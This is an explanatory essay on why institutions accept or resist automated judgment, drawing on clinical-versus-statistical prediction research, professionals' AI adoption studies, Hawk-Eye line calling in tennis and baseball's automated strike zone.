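# Why some institutions accept automated judgment and others reject it

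## What automated judgment is, and what counts as accepting it

Automated judgment is a decision about a particular person, act or event that a machine makes, or largely settles, under some rule or standard. Line calls at Wimbledon are a clear example. Since 2025, cameras and a computer have replaced the line judges and ruled every ball in or out. Criminal sentencing also applies rules to a particular event and binds the person judged, but machines play a much smaller part in it. Some American courts give the judge a computer's estimate of how likely the defendant is to offend again, but the judge still decides the sentence.

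The definition covers much more than recent AI. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of procedure that a computer can carry out. A mechanical rule is any step-by-step method for turning data into a decision, such as an income threshold for a tax credit. An actuarial rule is a mechanical rule based on how often something happened in past cases, as a credit score is. Either one produces automated judgment when a machine applies it to a person, so a weather forecast does not count because it makes no decision about anyone.

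### Four forms of automation

Institutions differ in how much of a decision they give to a machine. The smallest share is advice, where a person considers the machine's output along with the rest of the file and decides for themselves. Under human sign-off, the machine recommends a decision and a person formally makes it. In a challenge system, a person decides first and an affected party may appeal to the machine. Under full automation, the machine's output is the decision unless someone appeals.

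It is hard to tell from outside whether a person uses a machine's output as advice or just signs off on it. A judge who reads a risk score before a long hearing formally makes the final decision, and so does a clerk who approves forty recommendations an hour. Psychologists who study hiring have terms for part of this distinction. *Holistic and Mechanical Combination in Psychological Assessment* (Neumann, Niessen and colleagues, 2022) describes "clinical synthesis", in which the decision-maker sees a formula's prediction and then forms an overall impression, and "mechanical synthesis", in which the person's impression goes into the formula with a fixed weight and the formula produces the answer. It classes the first as human judgment and the second as mechanical, based on whether the person or the formula does the final combining. That test is sensible, but it depends on the person in clinical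 synthesis doing some combining. If they only ever agree with the formula, the formula has largely settled the matter.

### Four parties who can say no

Acceptance here means that an institution uses the machine's decisions and that those affected comply without sustained protest, whether or not they like it. At least four parties are involved. The institution, such as a tournament, bank or hospital, chooses whether to install the system. A professional there, such as an umpire or a doctor, chooses how far to use it. The decision subject is the person the decision is about. The public watches, votes and sometimes complains on behalf of strangers.

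A hospital can buy a tool that its doctors never open. *Why Do Decision Makers (Not) Use AI?* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes organisational adoption, decision-maker adoption and reliance. Organisational adoption is the choice to procure and deploy a tool. Decision-maker adoption is a professional's voluntary choice to consult it regularly. Reliance is the rate at which the professional replaces an initial judgment with the machine's. Most laboratory research measures reliance by putting a tool in front of people and counting how often they defer to it, so it misses cases where a professional chooses not to consult the tool at all.

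To study that stage, the researchers interviewed 16 people in the United States between October 2023 and October 2024: six from medicine, four from journalism, four from public health and welfare, and two from law. Whether professionals took up a tool depended on their own background, what they thought of the AI, what might happen to them if it went wrong, and how they expected it to affect others, including their employers and the people they served. Journalists, lawyers and public-sector staff often used AI to search and sort large bodies of documents. Doctors seldom did, though they spend a good deal of time reading patient histories, which the tools could have reduced.

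Some of the reasons the interviewees gave have little to do with how good the software is. One objected to doctors being told what to do by an algorithm that would not also take on the malpractice liability. A lawyer complained that defence attorneys cannot cross-examine a risk score that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, as they could the probation officers and other experts who used to give that opinion. A public health worker was comfortable asking AI for spreadsheet formulas, because a wrong formula visibly fails as soon as someone types it in. Two lawyers are too few to represent a profession, and the researchers recruited people who already had experience with AI, so the sample probably leans towards people willing to use it. The models have also improved a great deal since 2024, but even a much better model would not resolve the complaints about liability and cross-examination.

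Decision subjects and the public are harder to study because they often have no choice, and much of the evidence about them comes from opinion polls. Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes, nearly 60% of which relied on surveys. They note that people tend to support AI more when it seems to add to human abilities, as in medical diagnosis, and less when it seems to replace judgment or threaten civil liberties. They also warn that researchers use "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably. They take acceptance to mean willingness to use AI, which fits a person choosing an app better than a borrower waiting for a bank's decision. People's stated opinions can also differ from their behaviour, as when someone tells a pollster that machines should never decide on loans but still applies for a loan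 that a machine will decide.

### The right to decide

Compliance may be only resignation. A borrower whom a formula turns down cannot make the bank ignore it, so the borrower's silence is weak evidence of acceptance. Legitimacy is the belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, even among people who dislike the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* separates this descriptive sense, which concerns people's beliefs about authority and goes back to the sociologist Max Weber, from a normative sense, which concerns whether the authority is justified. The descriptive sense is the workable one for comparing institutions, because researchers can find out whether players recognise the authority of a line-calling system without first settling whether they ought to.

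Legitimacy differs from accuracy, and also from trust, which is the expectation that a decision-maker will get things right or behave well. A tennis player may think the umpire has poor eyesight and still agree that the umpire's ruling stands. Everyone may believe a spectator who saw the bounce perfectly, but nobody thinks the spectator can award the point. Biały and colleagues suggest that trust in a diagnostic system may come partly from trust in the health service that runs it.

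*Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (Abiri 2026) draws the sharpest separation between legitimacy and good performance. It argues that people ask whether power is exercised rightfully, under rules they recognise, for reasons they can follow, and with some way to challenge the outcome. Good performance does not settle any of these questions. Abiri's main example is social media. Platforms greatly widened access to speech, but people still came to question why a handful of firms should set its terms. Meta, the owner of Facebook, responded by setting up an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews moderation decisions and issues reasoned opinions. In Abiri's view, such a board can make the company's moderation look more legitimate, but it cannot explain why the company should hold that power at all.

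Many critics of the platforms also thought they performed badly, by spreading falsehoods or removing the wrong posts, so the example does not separate legitimacy from performance. The argument also does not rule out that a long record of good decisions might eventually lead people to believe that the decision-maker has a right to decide. Better evidence comes from older work in psychology, where researchers measured accuracy directly and practitioners still held back.

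### Formulas and clinicians

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book comparing two ways of making predictions about a person from a file of information. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file and forms a judgment. In the mechanical method, a formula or table turns the same facts into a prediction. Meehl asked which method was more often right about matters such as parole, college grades and the outcome of psychiatric treatment. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that about 20 such comparisons were available in 1954, and that the mechanical method equalled or beat the experts in every one.

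The formulas were often crude. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess took 21 facts about each of 3,000 Illinois parolees, such as age and previous offences, and counted how many were favourable. Recht reports that one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable factors offended again, as did 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. The prison psychiatrists, who had the same facts, left a sizable fraction of the cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading personality and interest tests and an eight-page questionnaire and interviewing each student. An equation predicted the grades from two variables, an aptitude test score and the high school record. The counsellors did about as well as the equation for women and worse for men.

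Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), pooled this literature in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many studies. Grove and Meehl had described its design four years earlier. The team looked for every study in English since the 1920s that compared human predictions with mechanical ones on health or human behaviour, and found 136 studies containing 617 comparisons. They excluded studies in which the two methods had judged different people, since one might have had easier cases. They also required that both sides have the same information, or that one side have everything the other had and more. In most of the studies the clinicians had more information than the formula, and in none did they have less.

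For each study the team used the median difference in accuracy, and counted it as decisive only if it was at least as large as the gap between a 50% and a 60% hit rate. The formula won in 64 studies, the clinicians won in 8, and 64 were roughly a tie. On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The clinicians' experience and years of training made no real difference. The researchers had hoped to find the areas where experts do better, but were disappointed to find no obvious feature shared by the eight exceptions. Grove and Meehl were openly committed advocates of formulas, so a similar result from another team in 2006 makes the finding more credible. Recht reports that 52% of that team's 48 predictions favoured statistical methods, 38% were comparable and 10% favoured clinicians.

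Recht argues that formulas win such contests almost by definition. Suppose that everyone whose file shows the same facts must get the same prediction, p, between 0 and 1, and that the penalty for each prediction is the squared gap between p and the outcome (1 if the person reoffends, 0 if not). If a share q of that group reoffends, the average penalty is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is smallest when p equals q. The best prediction for everyone in the group is therefore the group's reoffending rate, and an actuarial table is a list of such rates. Judging predictions by their average penalty favours the actuary, provided the future resembles the past. This argument holds when both sides see the same data, but in most of the 136 studies the clinicians saw more, so they had a fair chance to do better on average and mostly did not.

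The clinicians' best reply is that some cases are exceptions to the formula. In Meehl's own example, a formula gives a professor a 0.84 probability (in the 1996 version) of going to the cinema on Friday night, but the professor has just broken a leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should overrule the formula. Grove and Meehl respond that the clinician and the formula have identical hit rates where they agree, so any difference must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were usually right in those cases, they would be more accurate overall, and they are not. But Grove and Meehl concede that this argument has a gap, because many disagreements arise when people weigh ordinary facts inconsistently, and those errors could be hiding a smaller number of sound exceptions. They knew of no study that had separated the two.

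An institution that decides thousands of cases can reasonably care about the average accuracy of its decisions, but a person whose case is being decided wants to know whether anyone has noticed any unusual fact that might make it an exception.

In this literature, "accurate" means more accurate than a clinician, which can be a low bar. One meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found that the algorithms put more than half of the people who later died by suicide or came to hospital for self-harm in the low-risk group, and did no better than older rating scales. In a trial on self-injury, *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, the model was right about 67% of patients and the clinicians about 63%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Doctors have decent grounds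 to distrust such tools. In much of the older literature, however, the formula was clearly better than the clinician, and usually cheaper. Meehl calculated that a case conference at a veterans' hospital cost at least 12 times as much as having a clerk apply a formula.

Most practitioners kept relying on their own judgment. Vrieze and Grove (2009), in *Survey on the Use of Clinical and Mechanical Prediction Methods*, wrote to 491 American clinical psychologists and got 183 replies. Of those who replied, 98% used their own judgment to combine information and 31% used mechanical methods. The most common reason for avoiding formulas was the belief that the whole idea is conceptually misguided. Neumann and colleagues later ran two surveys with 323 people involved in hiring, along with two focus groups that included clinical and educational psychologists. Many respondents still mostly combined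 information in their heads, usually in teams. Over half the sample in one survey came from a German network devoted to evidence-based hiring, so ordinary personnel offices may well use formulas less.

Grove and Meehl suggested that practitioners resist formulas because they fear for their jobs, their professional pride is wounded and they dislike being outdone by computers, but put most of the blame on poor scientific education. They did not test these conjectures, all of which locate the fault in the practitioner. When Neumann and colleagues asked practitioners, the two most common answers were that no algorithm was available and that other people with a stake in the decision would not accept one. Some did not believe the research. Those who did use formulas mainly wanted better predictions, so accuracy does matter, but it matters less when the people making the decisions can't see it.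 A psychologist who predicts that a patient will relapse may never learn what happened, and doesn't see in day-to-day work that an equation would have been right slightly more often.

### Five fields in late 2026

Sport, finance, medicine, courts and content moderation (policing what users post online) differ considerably in how far they accept automated judgment. The table simplifies each case.

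| Field | Usual form of automation | Who decides last | How contested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport | Full automation for line calls at most top tennis events; a challenge system in Major League Baseball; advice to referees in football | The machine in tennis and on baseball challenges; the referee in football | Little in tennis, a great deal in football |
| Finance | Full automation for many consumer loans, sign-off for larger or unusual ones | The lender's system, with staff review of some refusals | Little day to day, with recurring disputes about bias |
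| Medicine | Advice and sign-off | The clinician, apart from a few screening tools | Moderately, mostly over errors and liability |
| Courts | Advice, chiefly risk scores in parts of the United States | The judge or parole board | Heavily |
| Content moderation | Full automation for most removals on the largest platforms | The platform's system, with staff or an outside body on some appeals | Heavily, by users and governments |

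The size of the stakes does not explain why these rows differ. A refused mortgage can change a family's life and a line call rarely does, yet machines decide both. Other factors seem more likely to explain the differences. A line call, unlike a criminal sentence, has a checkable answer, meaning a correct result that someone can establish independently of the judge and soon enough to compare with the decision. Some rules give the person applying them discretion to weigh circumstances or overlook a small breach, and exact measurement removes that discretion. People may want someone to consider their own case, or they may distrust the human who would otherwise do it. Doctors control the tools they use and answer for the errors. A defendant expects a hearing and reasons, while a platform with millions of new posts a day could not hire enough people to provide them. A person's signature on a machine's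 decision may also matter to people, even when the signer changed nothing.

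## When the right answer can be checked: tennis line calls

For an answer to be checkable, it must rest on a fact that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment, there must be a quick way to confirm that fact, and the people affected must already agree on what decision follows from it. Line calls easily meet all three requirements. The ball touched the line or it didn't, whatever the line judge thought, and a camera can usually settle the matter in seconds. Both players also accept that a ball touching any part of the line is in, so they may dispute where it landed but not what the call should be.

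Most judgments about people either can't be checked soon after they are made or have no correct answer to check against. Whether a defendant will reoffend is a matter of fact, but the answer is known only long after sentencing. No one can look up how many years a burglar deserves.

### How Hawk-Eye finds a bounce

Hawk-Eye is the camera system that calls the lines at Wimbledon. Ingenia's *Wimbledon's technology is on point* (2025) describes about 12 cameras around the court, taking 340 pictures a second. In each picture, the software finds the centre of the ball. One camera shows only the ball's direction, but two cameras in known positions give two lines of sight, and the ball is where they cross. The extra cameras help when a player blocks a view.

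These positions trace the ball's path, but the cameras will hardly ever take a picture at the instant the ball lands. A serve at 150 miles an hour travels about 20 centimetres between pictures. So the software fits a curve through the positions, calculates where the curve meets the ground, and estimates which patch of court the ball pressed against. It then compares that patch with a stored map of the court, and if the patch overlaps the line, the ball is in. Paul Hawkins, who invented the system, explained in The New York Sun's *Despite Doubters, Hawk-Eye Proves Its Worth* that the height of the court has to be measured as well as the lines, because courts are not flat.

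The International Tennis Federation, which governs the sport, first tested Hawk-Eye in December 2004. According to ITF's *Line Calling* (2021), the testers fired balls at the lines from a cannon and a throwing machine while a camera one centimetre above the ground took 2,000 pictures a second. The camera could locate a bounce to within 0.9 mm, so the testers could check Hawk-Eye's answers against it. The federation required every call to be right unless the ball landed within 5 mm of the line's outer edge, and allowed no measurement to be off by more than 10 mm.

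Hawk-Eye's makers put its average error at 3.6 mm, about a twentieth of a tennis ball's 67 mm width. In their 2008 paper *You cannot be serious!*, Collins and Evans, two social scientists at Cardiff University, worked out how large individual errors could be. If the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), an average error of 3.6 mm means a standard deviation of about 4.5 mm. One measurement in 20 would then be off by more than about 9 mm, and one in 100 by more than 11.7 mm.

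A large error produces a wrong call only if the ball lands near the edge of the line and the error is in the wrong direction. Suppose that the error is entirely perpendicular to the line and that balls near the edge are equally likely to land on either side. Then a ball that Hawk-Eye shows as 1 mm in has a 41% chance of being out. The chance is 13% at 5 mm and about 2% at 9 mm. Across all balls landing within 20 mm of the edge, Hawk-Eye would be wrong about 9% of the time.

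Line judges and umpires did much worse on the same balls. Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2024), in *Human Responses to AI Oversight*, studied 109 men's matches from tournaments where Hawk-Eye recorded every bounce but nobody could appeal to it. The officials were wrong on 0.61% of all bounces, 13.9% of those within 100 mm of the line and 32.9% of those within 20 mm. That comes to about four wrong calls a match, compared with about one every two matches for Hawk-Eye on the assumptions above. The researchers treated Hawk-Eye's readings as correct, so some of the errors they counted against officials were Hawk-Eye's, but too few to change the comparison.

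The bell curve probably overstates how often Hawk-Eye makes large errors as well. The federation told Collins and Evans that a full evaluation normally used 100 to 120 bounces. If the errors had a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, a system would have only about a 7% chance of getting through 100 bounces without an error above 10 mm, so one that passed probably makes fewer large errors than the bell curve implies. The tests give less evidence about the closest calls, since only around a tenth of the bounces landed within 5 mm of the line. The system has probably improved since then, and Burges Salmon (2025), a law firm, gives a reported figure of 2.2 mm.

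### From television replay to full automation

Machines began helping tennis officials in 1980, when Wimbledon introduced an electronic aid called Cyclops. Hawk-Eye began as a slow-motion animation for television viewers and had no effect on the score. But Luke Aggas, a former director of tennis at Hawk-Eye, recalled that umpires and line judges were nervous about being shown up.

In January 2006 the Hopman Cup, a mixed team event, became the first officially sanctioned tournament to use electronic ball tracking to decide line calls. A men's tour event in Florida followed in March, the US Open later that year and Wimbledon in 2007. Line judges still made the calls, but each player could challenge two or three times a set and kept the challenge if it succeeded. Almog and colleagues note that players very rarely ran out of challenges. According to Aggas, only about 30% of challenges succeeded.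 A large screen showed the ball's path and landing point to the whole stadium, and crowds enjoyed it.

The psychologists who ignored Meehl's formulas seldom saw a formula outperform them, whereas tennis players and spectators saw Hawk-Eye overrule officials at almost every big tournament for more than a decade. The screen displayed only Hawk-Eye's own answer, so it could not prove that Hawk-Eye was right. But it got people used to treating that answer as final while human officials stayed on court and consulted Hawk-Eye only when a player asked.

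Even with more accurate cameras, a challenge could not restart a rally that a line judge had stopped by wrongly calling a ball out. The umpire had to guess whether the opponent would have reached the ball, then either replay the point or award it, which often angered a player. Umpires also began calling more close balls in once a machine could overrule them. Live calling avoids the problem of wrongly stopped rallies because the machine makes the first call.

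RNZ (2025) traces live calling to a 2017 experiment at an event for young players in Milan. The federation finished evaluating Hawk-Eye's live version in June 2020, and it spread during the pandemic, when tournaments wanted fewer people on court. The Australian Open switched in 2021, and the US Open also dropped its line judges. The men's tour required live calling at all its events from 2025. Wimbledon joined that summer, after 147 years of line judges. Feng Li of Bayes Business School reports in Armstrong (2025) that the system replaced about 300 of them, while some 80 stayed as on-court assistants who made no rulings. Each court also kept a chair umpire and a second official who watched the camera feeds.

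### A drawing of an estimate

Collins and Evans objected to the machine's graphic, not to tennis using the machine. Collins said in Sports Video Group's *Professors Say Public Needs to Know Sports Dispute Technology Not Perfect* (2008) that it was a great idea and that tennis should use it. But viewers see a crisp ball land on a crisp line and take it for a recording, when the picture is drawn from a calculation with an error of unknown spread.

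Collins and Evans's main example was the 2007 Wimbledon final. Rafael Nadal hit a ball that Roger Federer, the umpire and television viewers all thought was long, and Nadal challenged the "out" call. Hawk-Eye showed the ball in by 1 mm. Federer asked the umpire to switch the machine off, and the umpire refused. Hawk-Eye's makers later conceded that they could not prove the ball was in, though they thought it likely. They explained that a fast ball can touch the line and skid, so that it leaves the ground well beyond the line and looks out. Collins and Evans accepted that this could happen but doubted that a millimetre meant anything, because neither a painted line on grass nor a furry tennis ball has an edge that precise.

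They proposed that broadcasters show a margin of error or a confidence level with each call, and suggested that players might replay a point when the confidence fell below a threshold such as 99%. If the system's errors have a standard deviation of 4.5 mm, this would affect balls within about 10 mm of the edge, perhaps two or three a match, so the proposal was practical. But it is doubtful that replays would be fairer. If a ball is 90% likely to have been in, a replay takes the point from the player who probably won it, so accepting the machine's best estimate leads to fewer mistakes.

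They also suggested that the machine copy the officials' systematic errors, so that the game stayed the same at every level of play. For example, it would call a skidding ball out because every human judge would. Tennis did not adopt this proposal, which would have meant programming the machine to make calls its makers believed were wrong, with an error that varied with the speed of the shot.

Defenders of Hawk-Eye can reply that its error is the same for both players, since software is not affected by favouritism or nerves. In Tennishead's *Hawk-Eye is not at all accurate*, the French player Gilles Simon called the system inaccurate but admitted that players would rather suffer a machine's error than an umpire's, which feels personal. But the error is equal only on average, and a player hurt by a bad call on a set point may never benefit from a later one. Impartiality also doesn't answer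 the complaint about the graphic, which can still mislead the audience about how certain a call is.

In cricket, a ball that brushes the wicket without knocking off the bails, the two small pieces of wood on top, has not broken the wicket. Nobody calls the bails inaccurate, because the rules define breaking the wicket by whether the bails come off. Collins and Evans wrote that if Hawk-Eye became a definition in the same way, tennis players would talk about bad luck instead of error. Mirra Andreeva comes close to this in WTA's *Still seeing it, still calling it* (2025). She prefers electronic calling because "you cannot really argue with that", which saves her from thinking about whether a call was right.

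Making Hawk-Eye's calls final has made them harder to check. Officials tested the system against an independent camera before approving it, but nobody measures the bounce a second time during a match. Collins and Evans noticed that broadcasters at the 2008 Australian Open showed no ordinary replay when Hawk-Eye made a decision, so viewers had nothing to compare it with. Hawk-Eye is accepted on grass and hard courts partly because it is accurate and partly because players cannot see errors of a few millimetres on those surfaces.

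### Three missing calls at Wimbledon

On 6 July 2025, Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova of Russia was playing Sonay Kartal of Britain on Centre Court. At 4–4 in the first set, Pavlyuchenkova was one point from winning the game when Kartal hit a ball several inches long, but no call came. The umpire stopped play, told Kartal that he too had seen the ball out, and telephoned the officials off court. Rothenberg reports in *Calling Out for Humanity in Tennis* that television replays confirmed the ball was out, but the umpire ordered the players to replay the point. Pavlyuchenkova lost it and soon lost the game. She told the umpire that they had stolen the game from her, and suggested that officials could say whatever they liked because Kartal was local. Pavlyuchenkova won the match.

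Someone at Wimbledon switched off the tracking at one end of a court by mistake, and the system missed three calls before anyone noticed. Nobody had told the umpire that it was off, and he made the first two calls himself. Sally Bolton, chief executive of the All England Club, which runs Wimbledon, said he could have made the third as well (Fendrich, 2025, *Wimbledon blames human error for glaring mistake by electronic system*). The club apologised to both players, blamed human error and insisted that the tracking was accurate. It then removed the operators' ability to switch off the tracking manually.

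Rothenberg, a tennis journalist who wants line judges back, makes a good point about how the two systems fail. A tired line judge misses a ball now and then, but four or five line judges do not all stop making calls at once. Hawk-Eye makes fewer mistakes, but one wrong click can stop all line calls at that end of the court, and average accuracy doesn't measure this risk. The club's change removed one cause of unnoticed outages, but a warning to the umpire would also have dealt with the others. Earlier that year, a power cut hit a tournament in Madrid while Andreeva was serving for the match. The umpire knew the system was down and agreed to call the lines, and Andreeva won.

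Two days after the Centre Court failure, the system called a fault in the middle of a rally, and the players had to replay that point as well. Karen Khachanov said in RNZ's *I prefer line umpires, says Khachanov, after another Wimbledon error* (2025) that without line judges the courts felt too big and players felt lonely. The British players Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper had already doubted the calls, and Raducanu described some as "very wrong" in Otway's *Wimbledon issue emphatic response after complaints from Emma Raducanu and Jack Draper* (2025).

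The technology stayed in use after these failures. Both were obvious, and the club could trace the first to a person and make a specific change. Neither was evidence that the cameras measured badly when they were running. The failures were also rare. Warner, in *Hawk-Eye complaints at Wimbledon?*, counts two mishaps in ten days on 18 courts, when the show courts alone had seen more than 100,000 strokes the year before. A crew of line judges would have made more mistakes than that in a single match, though most would have been on much closer balls.

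Many players also liked the system. Aryna Sabalenka, then world number one, said she trusted it more than most referees, and Coco Gauff said tennis should use the technology if it has it. Some of the strongest objections had little to do with accuracy. Marin Čilić, a former US Open champion, complained that tennis had thrown out a family of people who loved the sport and had worked their way up through small tournaments. Danielle Collins, an American player, worried about lost jobs.

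Li, like Abiri, argues that accuracy alone does not make a decision legitimate, and Wimbledon gave players no formal way to challenge calls. But line calls need less explanation than most decisions. A player whose ball is called out already knows the reason, whereas a borrower refused a loan may not. Li also suspects that Wimbledon wanted to save money and speed up matches, which is a stronger point. Those motives would have kept the machine in place even if players had liked it less, so its survival is only partial evidence that they approve of it. Tournaments have since extended the technology. Dickson (2026), in *US Open's new red-light system enhances service fault and out calls*, reports that the 2026 US Open put red lights on the net posts of its two largest courts to accompany the calls.

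### Clay, where the ball leaves a mark

On clay the ball leaves a mark that anyone can inspect, so line calls there should be even easier to check. For years this made Hawk-Eye unnecessary on clay, where the umpire climbed down from the chair to look at the mark. The tournaments that adopted challenges in 2006 were played on other surfaces.

When live calling reached clay, a bounce could be judged by the system or by the mark it left, and the two sometimes disagreed. The WTA describes three cases from the spring of 2025. In Stuttgart, Sabalenka photographed a mark after the system called her shot out. The umpire, who had looked at the mark and agreed with the system, penalised her for taking the photo. In Madrid, Alexander Zverev photographed a mark that he thought showed an opponent's ball was out, though the system had called it in. Also in Madrid, an umpire inspected the mark of an apparent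 ace by Zheng Qinwen and called it out after the system had let it stand. Madison Keys, that year's Australian Open champion, liked that electronic calling reduced arguments but found it awkward to stare at a mark that was clearly out while the board showed the ball touching the line.

Automated line calling is harder on clay. The surface is loose and changes with the weather, so the court's height can stop matching the system's stored map. Because balls come in at a shallow angle, a small error in height causes a larger error in the calculated landing point. If the clay is 1 mm higher than the map, a ball arriving at 30 degrees lands about 1.7 mm short of where the system calculates, and one arriving at 15 degrees lands about 3.7 mm short. The mark the ball leaves is also imperfect evidence, since it depends partly on how much clay was there to move.

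Both professional tours still brought live calling to red clay. The French Open did not have to follow, because the four biggest tournaments, the Grand Slams, set their own rules. It was the only Grand Slam to use line judges in 2025 and 2026. The federation that runs it gave two reasons, accuracy and pride in its officials. AFP's *Roland Garros to keep line judges for 2026 tournament* (2025) reports that the organisers believed the human eye was still more reliable on clay. LaPresse (2025) quotes the federation on its training system and its claim that France is the best country at providing officials for the tour. The federation wanted to keep line judges for as long as possible, but conceded that the players could force a change if they all refused to play without live calling.

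A fourth-round call in 2026 put the policy under pressure. Casper Ruud held a set point against João Fonseca when Fonseca hit a forehand close to the line. The umpire inspected the mark and ruled the ball in, while the electronic system on television showed it out. Fonseca won the set and later the match. The next day the tournament director, Amélie Mauresmo, said that the machine was not 100% reliable on clay, so the tournament would continue to trust its officials. When asked whether the machine was less reliable than the human eye, she said she had no answer (Tennis Majors, *The machine is not 100% reliable*, 2026).

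Her argument holds the machine to a standard that no line judge meets. At the same tournament a year earlier, an umpire used the mark to overturn a line judge's wrong call on Elena Rybakina's second serve. The better case for the French system is that the mark lets officials correct such errors publicly, with evidence the players can see for themselves. The French Open can therefore check calls without cameras, and a federation that trains officials has good reason to prefer that method.

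An institution can therefore easily accept a machine whose answers can be checked, but it doesn't have to. Acceptance also depends on who can check them. Players on grass have little choice but to accept Hawk-Eye's call when a ball is a millimetre in or out, while players on clay can look at the mark. According to Tennis Majors, players want the same system at every tournament, but they also want the umpire to be able to overrule the machine when the mark plainly contradicts it. Associated Press (2026) reports that Mauresmo left the decision for 2027 open.

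## When exact measurement changes the rule: baseball and football

Electronic line calling applied the rules of tennis more reliably without changing them. For many other rules, the pattern of decisions officials make (the applied rule) has drifted slightly from the wording in the book (the written rule), and after enough years players expect the applied rule. Human officials can leave this difference unmentioned for a century, but whoever programs a machine has to enter numbers, and so has to choose between the written rule and the applied one.

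### The strike zone in the book and on the field

In baseball, when a pitcher throws to a batter who doesn't swing, the umpire behind home plate calls the pitch a strike or a ball. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls give the batter a free trip to first base, called a walk. A pitch is a strike if any part of it passes through the strike zone, an invisible box above the plate. Under the American rulebook, the box runs from just below the kneecap to the midpoint between the shoulders and the top of the trousers when the batter is crouched ready to swing.

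The same rulebook makes the umpire's judgment final. Wang, Kamino and colleagues (2026), in *Inside Baseball*, recall an old joke in which one umpire calls pitches as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and a third insists that they "ain't nothin'" until he calls them. The third umpire had a good case. A steeply dropping curveball that clips the front of the strike zone is a strike under the rulebook, but umpires nearly always call it a ball.

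The best measurements of the other ways umpires departed from the rulebook come from Korean baseball, whose top league handed every ball and strike call to a machine in 2024. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Who Gains When the Umpire Is a Machine?*, analysed more than a million pitches from before and after the change. Human umpires called strikes on borderline pitches 6.1 percentage points more often when the batter was well ahead in the count, and 6.7 points less often when one more strike would put the batter out, in effect helping whichever player was behind. They gave extra strikes to catchers skilled at "framing", which means catching a borderline pitch so that it looks more like a strike, and they seem to have slightly favoured star batters. They also set the top of the zone at about the same height above the ground for tall and short batters.

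Cho and Lee class the effects of the count, framing and stardom as rents, advantages that exist only because a person is judging. That label seems fair for the advantage star batters get. Framing is harder to classify, since catchers practise it for years and many fans admire it as an art. Umpires' leniency with two strikes could be bias or a sensible reluctance to end an at-bat on a doubtful pitch.

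### Seven years of choosing a zone

Major League Baseball began testing an automated strike zone in lower leagues in 2019. Wang and colleagues interviewed seven of its executives about what followed. The first version used a three-dimensional box, as the rulebook requires, and players complained about the curveballs it called strikes. Umpires told the league that if they called such pitches strikes, "the dugouts are going to go crazy". The league replaced the box with a flat rectangle, first at the front of the plate and later at its midpoint, where a dropping curveball is usually too low to be a strike. People thought the machine was wrong when it applied the written rule, so the league adjusted it to be closer to the rule as umpires applied it.

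In other respects the automated strike zone matches neither the rulebook nor the zone umpires had been calling. In 2023 the league tried setting the zone from each batter's crouch, but the tracking was unreliable and didn't measure any point between the hip and the shoulder. The league went back to a percentage of standing height. The top of the zone had already moved from 56% to 51% of height, and ended at 53.5%. Executives wanted a zone that would produce more hits and fewer strikeouts and walks. They found that a smaller zone cut strikeouts but added walks, and settled on one slightly smaller than the umpires' zone.

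| | American rulebook | American machine | Korean machine, since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | Midpoint between shoulders and top of trousers, in the batter's stance | 53.5% of standing height | 55.75% of registered height |
| Bottom | Just below the kneecap, in the batter's stance | 27% of standing height | 27.04% of registered height |
| Width | 17 inches (43.2 cm) | 17 inches (43.2 cm) | 47.2 cm |
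| Shape | A box above the plate | A flat rectangle at the middle of the plate | A rectangle, with height checked at the middle and back of the plate |
| Use | The umpire judges every pitch | Only when a player challenges | Every pitch, with no challenges |

For a batter six feet tall, the American machine's strike zone runs from 19.4 to 38.5 inches above the ground. The Korean machine's rectangular zone is about 18% larger in area for a batter of the same height. Korea's published rules do not settle whether a pitch that only partly overlaps the zone is a strike, a question an umpire could have left open indefinitely. Cho and Lee had to infer the answer from the machine's calls. The assumption that any overlap counts fit 98.6% of them, compared with 93% for the assumption that the whole ball must be inside.

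Wang and colleagues conclude that enforcement technology is better understood as the rule itself than as an approximation of it. Their interviews with eleven fans partly support this, since fans praised the machine's calls as correct although its zone differed from the one in the rulebook. One put its accuracy at 99%, citing the ten-second animation that stadiums show after a challenge. League officials have given a median error of 0.17 inches (about 4 mm) for locating the ball, but nobody can measure whether 53.5% of a batter's height is the right top for the zone. Called strikes could be checked only after the league had chosen a zone.

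### Why the league chose challenges

The minor leagues tried full automation, in which the umpire heard the machine's call through an earpiece, and from 2022 a challenge system as well. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred challenges, 38% preferred human umpires alone and 8% wanted the machine to call every pitch. Among fans, 47% preferred challenges, 30% human umpires alone and 23% full automation.

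A general dislike of machines does not explain these results well. Under a challenge system, the machine's call is final whenever a player asks for it, and about half of each group wanted that system, but players and coaches almost unanimously rejected full automation. One reason was that it would make framing worthless, along with the careers of catchers who are paid for it. Wang and colleagues add that choosing when to challenge is also a skill, so the challenge system gives players a role. The umpires' view is unclear, though several executives said that some umpires would prefer full automation, which would spare them from public correction.

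### The 2026 season

The league introduced challenges in every regular-season game in 2026. According to the *ABS Dashboard* (2026) on Baseball Savant, the league's statistics site, the umpire calls the pitch, and only the batter, pitcher or catcher may challenge the call, without help from the coaches. The player does so by immediately tapping their cap or helmet, and the stadium screen then shows where the pitch crossed the plate. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. A team that has none left at the start of an extra inning gets another.

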